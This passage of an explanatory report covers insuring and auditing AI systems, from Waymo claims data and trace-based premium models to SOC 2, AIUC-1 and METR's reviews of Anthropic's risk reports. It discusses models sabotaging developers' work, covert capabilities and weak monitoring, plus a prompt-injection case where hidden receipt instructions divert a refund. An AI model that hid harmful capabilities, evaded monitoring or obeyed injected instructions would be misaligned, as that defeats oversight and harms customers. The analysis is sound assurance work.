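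That study covered 3.8 million Waymo miles and found no injury claims and 76% fewer property claims than human drivers would have had. The second study, in December 2024, covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had nine property claims, 88% fewer than human drivers would have had, and two injury claims, 92% fewer. Compared with recent cars with driver-assistance features, Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

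These percentages imply that human drivers would have caused about 25 injury claims over the same distance, rather than two. Two is a small count, but even the upper end of its 95% interval, about seven, would be a reduction of more than 70%. The earlier figure of 100% was much weaker evidence. At the same human rate, drivers would have caused only about four injury claims in 3.8 million miles. By the rule of three, a record of no claims is compatible with a true average as high as three, so the real reduction could have been as small as a fifth.

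Waymo has a stake in these results, and no newer comparison of its insurance claims seems to be public. Its more recent figures count crashes instead. In September 2026 Waymo said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has independently checked Waymo's crash record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

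To get these figures, the researchers had to decide which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They kept only 22% of the 736 crashes, because companies must report scrapes that people ignore. Using insurance claims avoids much of this difficulty because claims are reported more often and more consistently. The IIHS count also includes crashes that other drivers caused, which probably explains part of the gap between its 68% and Swiss Re's 88%.

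The miles may not be comparable either. Half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, against 8% of human drivers' crashes (Jacobs, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). NAMIC, an American insurers' association, wants more data on frequency, severity, causes and repair costs before insurers charge different rates for automated miles (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). An insurer couldn't even calculate a crash rate for most of Waymo's competitors, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage.

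### Pricing a new city

An insurer also has to set prices for places where the software has never driven. Jang (2026) tried this in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, using 648 crashes that Waymo reported between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The table shows the result of the credibility method, which blends each city's crash rate with the overall average of 5.59 crashes per million miles.

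| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on the city's own record | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Even with nearly 47 million miles, the Phoenix record gets less than half the weight. Austin's crash rate is probably overstated because Jang divided the recent miles among the cities according to their shares of all miles since Waymo's launch. Austin started late, so its share of the recent miles is probably larger.

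Most of these crashes are minor, and an insurer pays only for those that lead to claims. The second Swiss Re study found 11 claims in 25.3 million miles, or 0.43 per million, so Waymo reports about 13 crashes for every liability claim. The ratio is approximate because the crash and claim figures cover different periods and follow different reporting rules. As with the refund agent's failures, an insurer would need to know that ratio before it could turn a crash rate into a premium.

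For Miami, before any local driving, Jang's model gives a 95% range of 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold spread. The central estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver, between 0.68 and 1.18, also look too low, since even Phoenix had 2.90. The calculation probably leaves out the effect of the software version that did most of the driving, which the model associates with a crash rate about six times the baseline.

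Jang estimates a separate effect for each software version because a new release can change the risk overnight, whereas the population of human drivers changes slowly. This also splits the record into smaller pieces, so an insurer may have many miles in total but few for the current version in a particular city.

### Half price when the software drives

Lemonade, an American insurer, charges different rates for human and automated driving. In January 2026 it began offering Tesla owners in Arizona about 50% off its per-mile rate whenever Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software is engaged. The discount has since expanded to other states, including Colorado in June. With the owner's permission, Lemonade connects to the car and counts FSD miles and manual miles separately, so nobody has to report mileage or install a device. Lemonade also uses the software version and the precision of the car's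 sensors in setting its prices.

The discount applies only to the per-mile part of the bill, as IBTimes UK's *Tesla Drivers Get 50% Insurance Cut* points out. Suppose a driver pays $40 a month plus 6 cents a mile and drives 1,000 miles, 600 of them with FSD. Halving the rate for the FSD miles cuts the bill from $100 to $82.

FSD, unlike Waymo's taxis, requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. The crash record of FSD miles therefore depends on the driver as well as the software, which makes the comparison with manual miles harder to interpret. If owners use FSD mainly on easy roads, its miles would have fewer crashes even if the software drove no better than they do. The discount gives them a reason to also use it on harder roads, where the old figures may not apply. The insurer also needs a rule for crashes in which the driver takes over a second before impact, because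 counting them as manual would make FSD look safer than it is.

InsideEVs noted at the launch that it was unclear what data the discount relied on, and Lemonade doesn't appear to have published claims results for FSD miles since then. *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money* (Cueto, 2026) reports that the company's overall loss ratio was rising in November, but Lemonade also insures homes and pets, so this is very weak evidence about FSD. For now, the discount shows what one insurer is willing to charge for automated miles, but not what those miles cost it in claims.

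### Why driving is a favourable case

Miles are an obvious unit of exposure for self-driving cars, which record them automatically. Claims are frequent, at nearly five per million miles in Swiss Re's data on human drivers. Insurers can compare the software's record with decades of records on human drivers. Crashes also usually damage somebody's car, which gives that person a reason to complain.

The airline's refund agent has few of these advantages. A refund is a reasonable unit of exposure, but the underwriter expected only 0.6 claims a year. A human baseline exists only if the airline kept records of its clerks' mistakes, and overpayments may go unnoticed.

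Even driving becomes harder to price as the software improves, because claims become rarer. At 0.43 claims per million miles, Waymo would need to drive about 2.5 billion miles to reach the 1,082 claims that the older actuarial rule requires before a claims record gets full weight. That is nine times the distance it had driven by September 2026.

### From a trace to an expected claim

No insurer has published a large record of claims for AI agents. Xu and colleagues propose a method, trace-economic underwriting, for estimating expected claims without such a record. Its unit of exposure is one task performed by one agent for one customer, because the same action can be harmless in a test database but ruinous in a bank's database.

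Software first sorts each action in the trace into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. It then scores the action on five dimensions:

- irreversibility, or how hard the action is to undo;
- blast radius, or how many files, records or people it affects;
- uncertainty about whether the agent chose the right action;
- timing within the task;
- attribution, or how clearly the log would tie a loss to this action.

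The last four go into a weighted average, and irreversibility multiplies the result:

action score = irreversibility × weighted average of the other four

An action that scores 0 for irreversibility, such as reading a file, therefore has an action score of 0 whatever it scores on the other dimensions. A change to a file with saved earlier versions scores 0.10 for irreversibility, a completed payment 0.90 and a permanent deletion 1.00.

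The trace's overall score, R, gives extra weight to its worst moments, so that many harmless steps can't hide a dangerous one:

R = 0.6 × average action score + 0.4 × average of the worst fifth of actions

An S-shaped curve turns R into a probability of loss:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6R))

The customer's assets and type of work determine how large a loss could be, and the contract determines how much of it the insurer pays:

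expected claim = p × attribution × insurer's share × average loss above the deductible, up to the limit

Finally, the premium adds a charge for very bad outcomes:

premium = 1.05 × expected claim + λ × tail loss + $50

Tail loss is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, λ is how heavily the insurer charges for it, and the $50 pays for administration.

### One database migration

In Xu and colleagues' worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then converts a live customer database. Eight of the ten actions in the trace, such as reading files and running tests, score 0. Editing the program scores 0.081. Converting the database scores 0.621, because the agent overwrites live records without a trial run.

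The average score is 0.070. With 0.621 as the worst-case figure, R is 0.290 and the probability of loss is 22.1%. The potential loss is $29,200, so the expected loss is $6,453. Xu and colleagues put the tail loss at about $18,327 and set λ at 0.3, which gives a premium of $12,324.

Two of these figures don't fit the paper's own definitions. The worst fifth of ten actions is two actions, but the example includes only the database conversion. Including the edit lowers the probability to about 13%. If a loss has even a 13% chance and averages $29,200, the worst 5% of outcomes must average at least $29,200, well above the example's $18,327. Correcting both figures changes the premium only slightly, to about $12,800, because the errors nearly cancel. But the example also has an alarm that goes off when the probability passes 15%. With the corrected probability, the alarm would not go off and the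 agent would convert the database.

The example also leaves out the contract terms. With a $2,000 deductible, an attribution score of 0.9 and the customer bearing a fifth of the loss, the expected claim at the original probability would be about $4,300.

An insurer has to quote a premium before the task's own trace exists. Xu and colleagues propose setting rates from completed traces of similar tasks, and using the live trace to decide whether to stop the agent or call in a person. In this case an engineer's review, which they put at $80, would be much better value.

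A high score means that an action could do a lot of damage, not that it was wrong. Every refund the airline's agent sends is a completed payment, so a trace in which it refunds the right passenger would score much the same as one in which it refunds a stranger. On 5,000 real coding traces, the method ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Xu and colleagues also found signs that failed tasks can score lower than successful ones in customer service, where an agent may fail because the rules prevent it from acting. An insurer would have to refit the curve before using it on refunds.

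### How much of the accuracy is built in?

Xu and colleagues tested their prices on 25,000 simulated tasks. The simulated customers ranged from firms that let agents only read documents, with about $2,000 at risk, to financial firms with about $250,000 at risk. A flat premium differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for prices based on the trace and the customer.

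The simulation's design made that result likely. For each task, the program drew a hidden probability of failure, then generated the trace by adding small random errors to it. The trace therefore gave an insurer a close approximation of the failure probability, which no real log contains.

The flat premium was also easy to beat. In the scenarios, the expected loss averages $75,200 for financial tasks, $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support work and $300 for documents, with an overall average of $19,900. Xu and colleagues report that flat pricing overcharges low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and subsidises financial customers by up to $55,000. Those amounts are almost exactly the differences between each category's average and the overall average. Asking applicants what their agent does would therefore remove most of the unfairness without anyone reading a trace.

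The researchers also used 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding agents' attempts to repair software. The traces record what agents did, but rules assigned each one an imaginary customer and a loss in dollars. When the researchers set prices using the other types of customer and tested them on coding firms, trace-based pricing cut the average error from $4,067 to $271. The low error is partly a result of using the same rules to produce both the "true" losses and the main ingredients of the price.

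Xu and colleagues checked the size of their assumed losses against 31 public incidents, from the Air Canada refund to cyberattacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more. None was an insurance claim for an AI agent. They say their results can help rank pricing methods but are not final rates.

An expert also reviewed 300 of the real traces and left 295 labels unchanged. However, the suggested labels were already filled in, and people tend to accept plausible suggestions. The expert fully agreed with the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of cases and partly agreed in the rest. The expert checked whether the labels made sense, but the dollar amounts remained untested.

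### Premiums don't prevent losses

On the 1,000 coding traces, better pricing did not reduce losses, because a premium only changes who pays. The rules cut the tail loss by 72%, from about $11,000 to $3,069, by sending a task for review whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. They sent 18.8% of tasks. Stopping every deletion, database change and payment meant intervening in 25.7% of tasks and left a tail loss of $5,018. A panel of AI reviewers also cut the tail loss to $3,069 but sent 51.3% of tasks for review.

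The 72% depends on the program's assumption that a review would prevent a set share of the loss, since nobody stopped an agent in this experiment. The comparison between the methods is more useful because it suggests that an insurer could require fewer reviews by considering what an action puts at risk as well as what kind of action it is.

Accurate prices didn't keep the simulated insurer solvent either. With λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of portfolios. Raising λ to 1.0 increased that to 79.8%, which still left a shortfall in about one in five. The simulation gave the insurer no capital or reinsurance, both of which a real insurer would have.

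Customers would notice the higher charge. With λ at 1.0 and the paper's original figures, insuring the database conversion would cost about $25,200 to cover a potential loss of $29,200. Even with λ at 0.3, only 14.8% of the simulated customers bought cover.

### Why the agent needs a defined role

Xu and colleagues argue that insurers can price agents this way only in a defined role, which means a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable traces. Their theorem implies that the number of past traces an insurer needs grows in proportion to the number of features it uses to describe them. If the refund agent has ten features per step and never takes more than 20 steps, the insurer has at most 200 features to consider. The number of features has no upper limit for a general-purpose agent that can use any tool for any length of time.

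The theorem doesn't establish how many traces would be enough in practice, because one of its constants is unspecified. It also assumes that tasks are independent and come from the same distribution, which stops being true when a model update changes all of them at once. And it doesn't prove that general-purpose agents are unpredictable, since an insurer could compress their traces into a few features. Xu and colleagues accept this but argue that a contract built on such a summary would be hard to apply, because the customer wouldn't know which activities were covered and a claims adjuster couldn't check why a task had received its price.

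That practical argument is more convincing than the theorem. But Waymo's record suggests that risk may still vary widely within a defined role. Its taxis do one job in mapped areas, and the IIHS found them 76% less likely to crash than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% less likely in San Francisco.

The refund agent's role is narrow enough to qualify, but Xu and colleagues would set strict conditions on its policy. They would reprice the cover after a major model upgrade and require the airline to disclose the agent's transaction limits and how much it does without supervision. They would also exclude losses from prompt injection unless the airline had followed specified controls on what the agent reads. If the airline skipped those controls, it would not be covered when a passenger hid instructions in a receipt and collected someone else's refund.

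## What does an AI audit establish?

The payment records that help an underwriter set a price can also help an auditor check the airline's claims. Suppose a larger airline also requires staff to approve every refund above $500, and its agent paid 10,000 such refunds last year. An auditor gets from the airline's claim to a conclusion in six steps.

| Step | In this audit |
|---|---|
| Claim | Last year, staff approved every refund above $500 before the money left |
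| Criterion | An approval counts if a named employee gave it before payment, for the same card and amount; the auditor will tolerate up to 5% of payments without one |
| Evidence | The card processor's list of payments, and approvals recorded on a separate server |
| Sample | 60 payments, drawn at random from the 10,000 |
| Exception | Any sampled payment with no matching approval |
| Conclusion | The auditor found no exceptions, and is 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the payments lacked approval |

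The auditor has to set the criterion before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, it is tempting to accept an approval that a supervisor gave four minutes after the payment went out.

The auditor also has to draw the sample from the card processor's list of refunds, which includes refunds that nobody approved. Those refunds would never appear in the approval records, so if the auditor picked 60 entries from those records and looked for the matching payments, every payment would have an approval.

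### Sixty clean payments

The calculation behind the rule of three also gives the highest share of unapproved payments, p, that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample of 60:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.9%

The airline claimed that staff approved every refund, but the audit supports only the claim that they approved at least 95%. Of 10,000 refunds, about 490 could have gone out without approval.

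A small sample can easily miss rare failures. If 1% of the refunds, or 100, lacked approval, an auditor who checked 60 would find nothing wrong 55% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% would take a sample of about 300, and lowering it to 0.1%, or ten refunds, would take about 2,600.

A single exception raises the limit to 7.7%, above the 5% the auditor was willing to tolerate. The auditor can't replace the payment that produced the exception with another one. If the auditor had planned for one exception from the start, a sample of 93 would have been enough to keep the limit at 5%.

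Random samples are also poor at finding failures concentrated in a short period. Suppose the approval server failed for a weekend and 150 refunds went out unchecked. A random sample of 60 would miss all of them 40% of the time. An auditor who first read the outage records would know to look at that weekend.

The auditor may not need a sample for this claim, because software can match all 10,000 payments against the approvals and list any payment without one. Sampling is still necessary when a person has to judge each case, for example to decide whether the supervisor had the right booking on the screen.

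The finding can help an underwriter estimate the expected loss. In the earlier invented example, 3% of the large refunds the agent proposes are wrong, each wrong one costs $900, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see. If staff approved all 10,000 payments, about 31 were wrong, costing about $28,000. If 4.9% went out without approval, about 44 were wrong, costing about $40,000. The audit therefore narrows this part of the estimate to a range $12,000 wide.

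But the auditor checked only that approvals existed, not whether the reviewers were paying attention. If the reviewers catch half the errors instead of 90%, the wrong payments cost about $137,000 even with every approval in place. The underwriter would learn more from planting known errors in the review queue than from a larger sample of approvals.

### A control on one day and a control for a year

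The agent's developer may sell it to several airlines, each of which would like assurance about the developer's controls. A SOC 2 report, which American accountants devised for companies that provide services to others, lets one audit serve all these customers. It always covers security, and the developer can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately).

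In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For example, the auditor might confirm that on 30 June the payment system was set to hold refunds above $500 for approval. A developer that switched this rule on in the last week of June and off in July could get a clean Type 1 report. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months, which requires evidence from the whole period.

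The amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on who or what operates the control. A supervisor's care can vary over the year, so the auditor samples approvals from the whole year. Software that blocks every unapproved payment behaves the same way each time unless someone changes it, so the auditor may need to try only a few refunds and then check the change records to confirm that nobody altered the block or gave themselves permission to bypass it. This reasoning doesn't apply to the language model inside the agent, because the model can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

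A Type 2 report is more useful to an underwriter than the auditor's opinion alone, because it lists each test and its result. A developer can receive a clean opinion even if the auditor found that two of 60 approvals were late. The report also shows whether the developer excluded the model provider from the audit, which accountants call carving it out. The auditor's conclusions may also depend on customers doing certain things themselves, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. If an airline using the system leaves a former supervisor's account open, the developer's clean report offers the airline little protection against that person approving refunds.

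A developer can pass a SOC 2 audit without anyone examining what its agent tells passengers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, tells auditors of AI applications to obtain the SOC 2 report and check whether its scope included AI-specific risks. It also calls for an independent audit of the application's controls at least every 12 months.

### What four standards require about invented answers

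Suppose a stranded passenger asks the refund agent about hotels, and it promises her a voucher the airline doesn't offer. A comparison by Trout and colleagues shows that four documents companies cite as evidence of responsible AI treat this risk very differently.

| Document | What it applies to | What it requires about invented answers | What a company can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing AI | A defined process for checking its AI systems | A certificate for the management system |
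| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Nothing; it recommends action | No certification exists |
| STAR for AI | Security and other controls around an AI service | A general check on outputs | A listing based on self-assessment or outside assessment |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent | A passed test | A certificate for the agent |

The differences are real, but the chosen example favors AIUC-1. This is to be expected, because AIUC staff and their co-authors made the comparison and AIUC-1 is AIUC's own standard.

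ISO/IEC 42001 is published by the international standards bodies that define "inspection" and "certification". They are unrelated to the Insurance Services Office and its policy exclusions. Certification shows that the airline has decided how to validate its AI systems, has written the method down and follows it. The airline could decide to use 50 test questions and accept two invented answers. The certifier could challenge that choice as unsuitable for the risk, but the standard sets no maximum error rate.

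In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). The standard makes certificates from different bodies easier to compare, but it does not help compare the error rates of the certified organizations' AI agents.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance on governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. In a companion document on generative AI, NIST calls invented answers "confabulation" and suggests, for example, that companies check the sources an AI system cites. Companies can't pass or fail either document, so a vendor's claim to be "NIST certified" for AI risk management can only refer to some consultant's opinion.

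STAR for AI is the Cloud Security Alliance's programme for AI services. It extends a register where cloud companies already publish their security assessments. A requirement to validate outputs could lead a developer to screen for vouchers the AI has made up, but the developer could also meet it with a filter that removes card numbers and offensive language but not made-up vouchers.

AIUC-1 comes closest to what an underwriter wants because it requires testers to question the agent and count its wrong answers. But a pass is informative only to a reader who knows the questions and the pass mark. If the testers asked about fares and luggage but never about hotels, the agent could pass and still invent the voucher.

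A management system can deal with problems that no tester thought of. If an airline's AI agent issues a worthless hotel voucher and a passenger complains, an airline with a working ISO/IEC 42001 process should record the complaint, find the cause and correct it, both for that agent and for any others it runs. An AIUC-1 certificate covers only one agent, so it doesn't extend to a chatbot installed by the airline's personnel department. An underwriter insuring all of an airline's AI has reason to want both.

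### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

AIUC-1 groups its requirements under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Reliability covers invented answers and tool calls the agent shouldn't make, such as a refund to the wrong card. Some requirements call for technical tests. Others, especially under safety and society, involve judgements that are hard to test, and a company can meet them with documents alone. Two agents with the same certificate may therefore have met some requirements with evidence of very different strength.

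According to the audit firm Schellman, certification starts with AIUC helping the company close the gaps between its practices and the standard, which may mean changing policies, operations or the software itself. AIUC then runs the technical tests on the live system, including attempts to provoke invented answers, leaked data, harmful output and unsafe tool calls. Finally, Schellman examines the evidence and decides whether the company conforms to the standard. It describes itself as an independent assessor only and gives the client no advice.

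The British standards body BSI performs a similar role. BSI says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it audits operational controls, which cover a company's governance, policies and processes. The certificate therefore combines an outside auditor's check of how the company is run with AIUC's own tests of how the agent behaves, and AIUC also sells the insurance.

The company has to repeat the technical tests every quarter and the audit every year. If an airline gets its certificate in January and the model provider replaces the model in June, the certificate stays valid until the following January. A quarterly test in July would be the first evidence about the new model. An underwriter should therefore ask for the latest test results as well as the certificate, and check that both name the model version, tools and data the agent uses now.

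ElevenLabs, which sells software for building AI voice agents, obtained AIUC-1 certification and insurance linked to it in early 2026. A hotel chain that builds an agent on the ElevenLabs platform writes its own instructions and connects the agent to its own booking system. Tests of ElevenLabs' agents can show how well the platform resists manipulation, but not whether the hotel's agent quotes the right cancellation terms, unless the testers examined that agent too. The hotel also has to read the insurance policy to learn whether it pays for the hotel's losses or only for claims against ElevenLabs.

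### Four levels of assurance for the leading AI companies

An airline's claim about approvals is narrow enough to check against payment records. The companies that train the most capable models make much broader claims, for example that the risk of catastrophe from their models is low. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test such claims against the practices of the whole company. An auditor who examined only the public version of a model would miss a more capable version that staff use internally, and would learn nothing about how well the company protects its models from theft.

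Four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit supports. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The auditor may find faults in what the company shows, but can't rule out that the company has omitted something important.

At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's word and considers risks across the organisation. If the company states that a safety committee approved a release, the auditor could read the committee's records and interview its members. That should expose many false or careless statements, but a company determined to deceive could still prepare misleading records and coach the people interviewed.

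An AAL-3 audit leaves fewer assumptions unchecked than audits at lower levels. The auditor can rule out company deception serious enough to affect the conclusion only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They don't consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 technically or organisationally feasible yet.

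The main difficulty is proving that nothing is missing. The auditor of the refund agent has the card processor's list, which contains every payment, including any the airline would rather hide. No equivalent list exists of everything an AI company has trained or run. To rule out a hidden model, the auditor would need a trustworthy account of how the company used its computing hardware, but one that doesn't reveal secrets a competitor could exploit. Trials of protected hardware might lead to a way of producing such an account, but they have involved only small systems. Brundage and colleagues call for research and early pilots to make the two higher levels possible at a reasonable cost.

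### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's claims about its own models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on catastrophic risks. One section covered the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

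Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the case as eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably couldn't do much harm unnoticed. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour in a way Anthropic doesn't know about. The report also claims that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Because the claims are separate, a reviewer can accept one and reject another. But "unlikely" and "low" don't give the reviewer a threshold comparable to the 5% in the refund audit.

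Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that case for METR. Their review, which they call relatively lightweight, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. METR made minor changes after comments from Anthropic but did not alter its conclusions.

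The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

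METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted much of the evidence for it, so someone who reads only that METR agreed could misunderstand the result. In the refund audit, by contrast, a clean sample is evidence that the approval control worked. METR's review would give an insurer no reason to lower a premium for Anthropic's monitoring.

METR's access has varied widely. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and asked more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risk of AI automating research and development, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

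By November, METR had much deeper access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other confidential data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. An insurer with an "if-then" commitment in its contract would care more about the second finding, because crossing the threshold triggers the promised action.

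With deeper access, METR saw evidence that it could not share with readers. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR listed, as far as it could, the important evidence it was unable to discuss. It also warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an outsider can't tell whether another expert would have interpreted it differently.

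The October review, by contrast, is fully public, but the reviewers saw little beyond Anthropic's own account. The practical answer for an insurer may be to obtain an audit's full findings under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar access for boards, executives and some regulators, with a shorter version for everyone else.

### Which laws require an outside audit?

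The main laws in California, New York and the European Union for companies that train the most capable models rely on published documents, reports to the authorities and the companies' own assessments. As enacted, none of these laws requires a company to hire an outside auditor every year to check its safety claims.

California nearly required yearly independent audits from 2026 under a 2024 bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors. With each new model, the developer must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it could comply by stating that it used none.

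SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, which gives a published framework more weight than a voluntary promise. But to enforce this, the state has to find out that a statement is false, and no auditor regularly checks.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require a yearly outside audit.

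The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, and to reduce the risks they find. Companies may do this evaluation themselves. Those that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. Testing a model is a narrower task than auditing the company.

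The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if a company provides insufficient information or the Commission suspects a systemic risk. This is closer to an investigation than to a regular audit, because it depends on the Commission deciding to act. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo yearly outside audits. An AI company would need such an audit for any service that the European Commission placed in that category. The auditor would examine risks such as the spread of illegal content, not whether the model might sabotage its developer.

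Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that in 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other American AI companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House, committing to independent external auditors. The companies still have considerable control over what the auditors can see, which risks they investigate and what they can tell the public.

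### When a finding expires

Most audit documents carry a date, but a change in the system can make a finding obsolete much sooner.

| Finding | Period it covers | What could end it early |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approved large refunds (SOC 2 Type 2) | The months the auditor tested | A new way to pay refunds that bypasses approval |
| The company manages AI by a defined process (ISO/IEC 42001) | Three years, with yearly check-ups | The people who ran the process leave |
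| The agent passed its tests (AIUC-1) | Three months for the tests, a year for the certificate | A new model, tool or set of instructions |
| Risk from misalignment was low (METR's October review) | Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 | A more capable model |

METR's finding is especially likely to become outdated because the reviewers relied mainly on what the models could not yet do. Each more capable model weakens their reason for agreeing with Anthropic. If the safeguards had persuaded them instead, the finding might still have applied to a new model that ran under the same safeguards. The review doesn't cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after the July cut-off.

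Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when one of them fails. For the refund agent, the auditor might write that the finding about approvals applies only while every refund above $500 passes through the same approval server. If the model provider replaced the model in June, that finding would stand, because the server would hold large refunds for approval whichever model proposed them, but the agent's test scores would lapse the same day. If the developer gave the agent a second way to pay, such as issuing travel credit, the test scores for fare questions might still be sound, but nobody would know whether staff were approving the credits.

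This works only if someone tells the auditor about the change. Brundage and colleagues propose automatic monitoring of fast-changing parts, such as settings, and a fresh review after a major release or a serious incident. Current practice relies more on the company's word. If a SOC 2 audit period ended in December and a customer asks for assurance in April, the developer commonly sends a "bridge letter" stating that its controls have not changed materially since December. The developer's managers sign the letter, and the auditor has not checked it.

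## Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor's work?

The airline usually chooses and pays the auditor of its refund agent. If one auditor would count a supervisor's late approval as an exception and another would let it pass, the airline has a reason to hire the lenient one. Auditors soon learn which findings lose them clients, so the airline can get a lenient audit without offering a bribe.

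The audited party also hires the auditor directly in financial accounting, credit ratings, food safety and carbon offsets. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no market that works differently. They tested an alternative on pollution auditors, whose figures others could check by repeating the measurements.

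### The trial in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of many highly polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

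These safeguards did little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. Many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements for what they were paid.

The trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and, working with the regulator, changed four things for the other 233:

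- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for an honest audit;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

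Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in chimney gases, the auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant and put 73% in a narrow band just below the limit. The engineers found 59% above the limit and 19% in that band. A reading just below the limit suited the plant and was unlikely to attract the regulator's attention.

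The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so better auditors can't explain the result. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, where the engineers found 14%.

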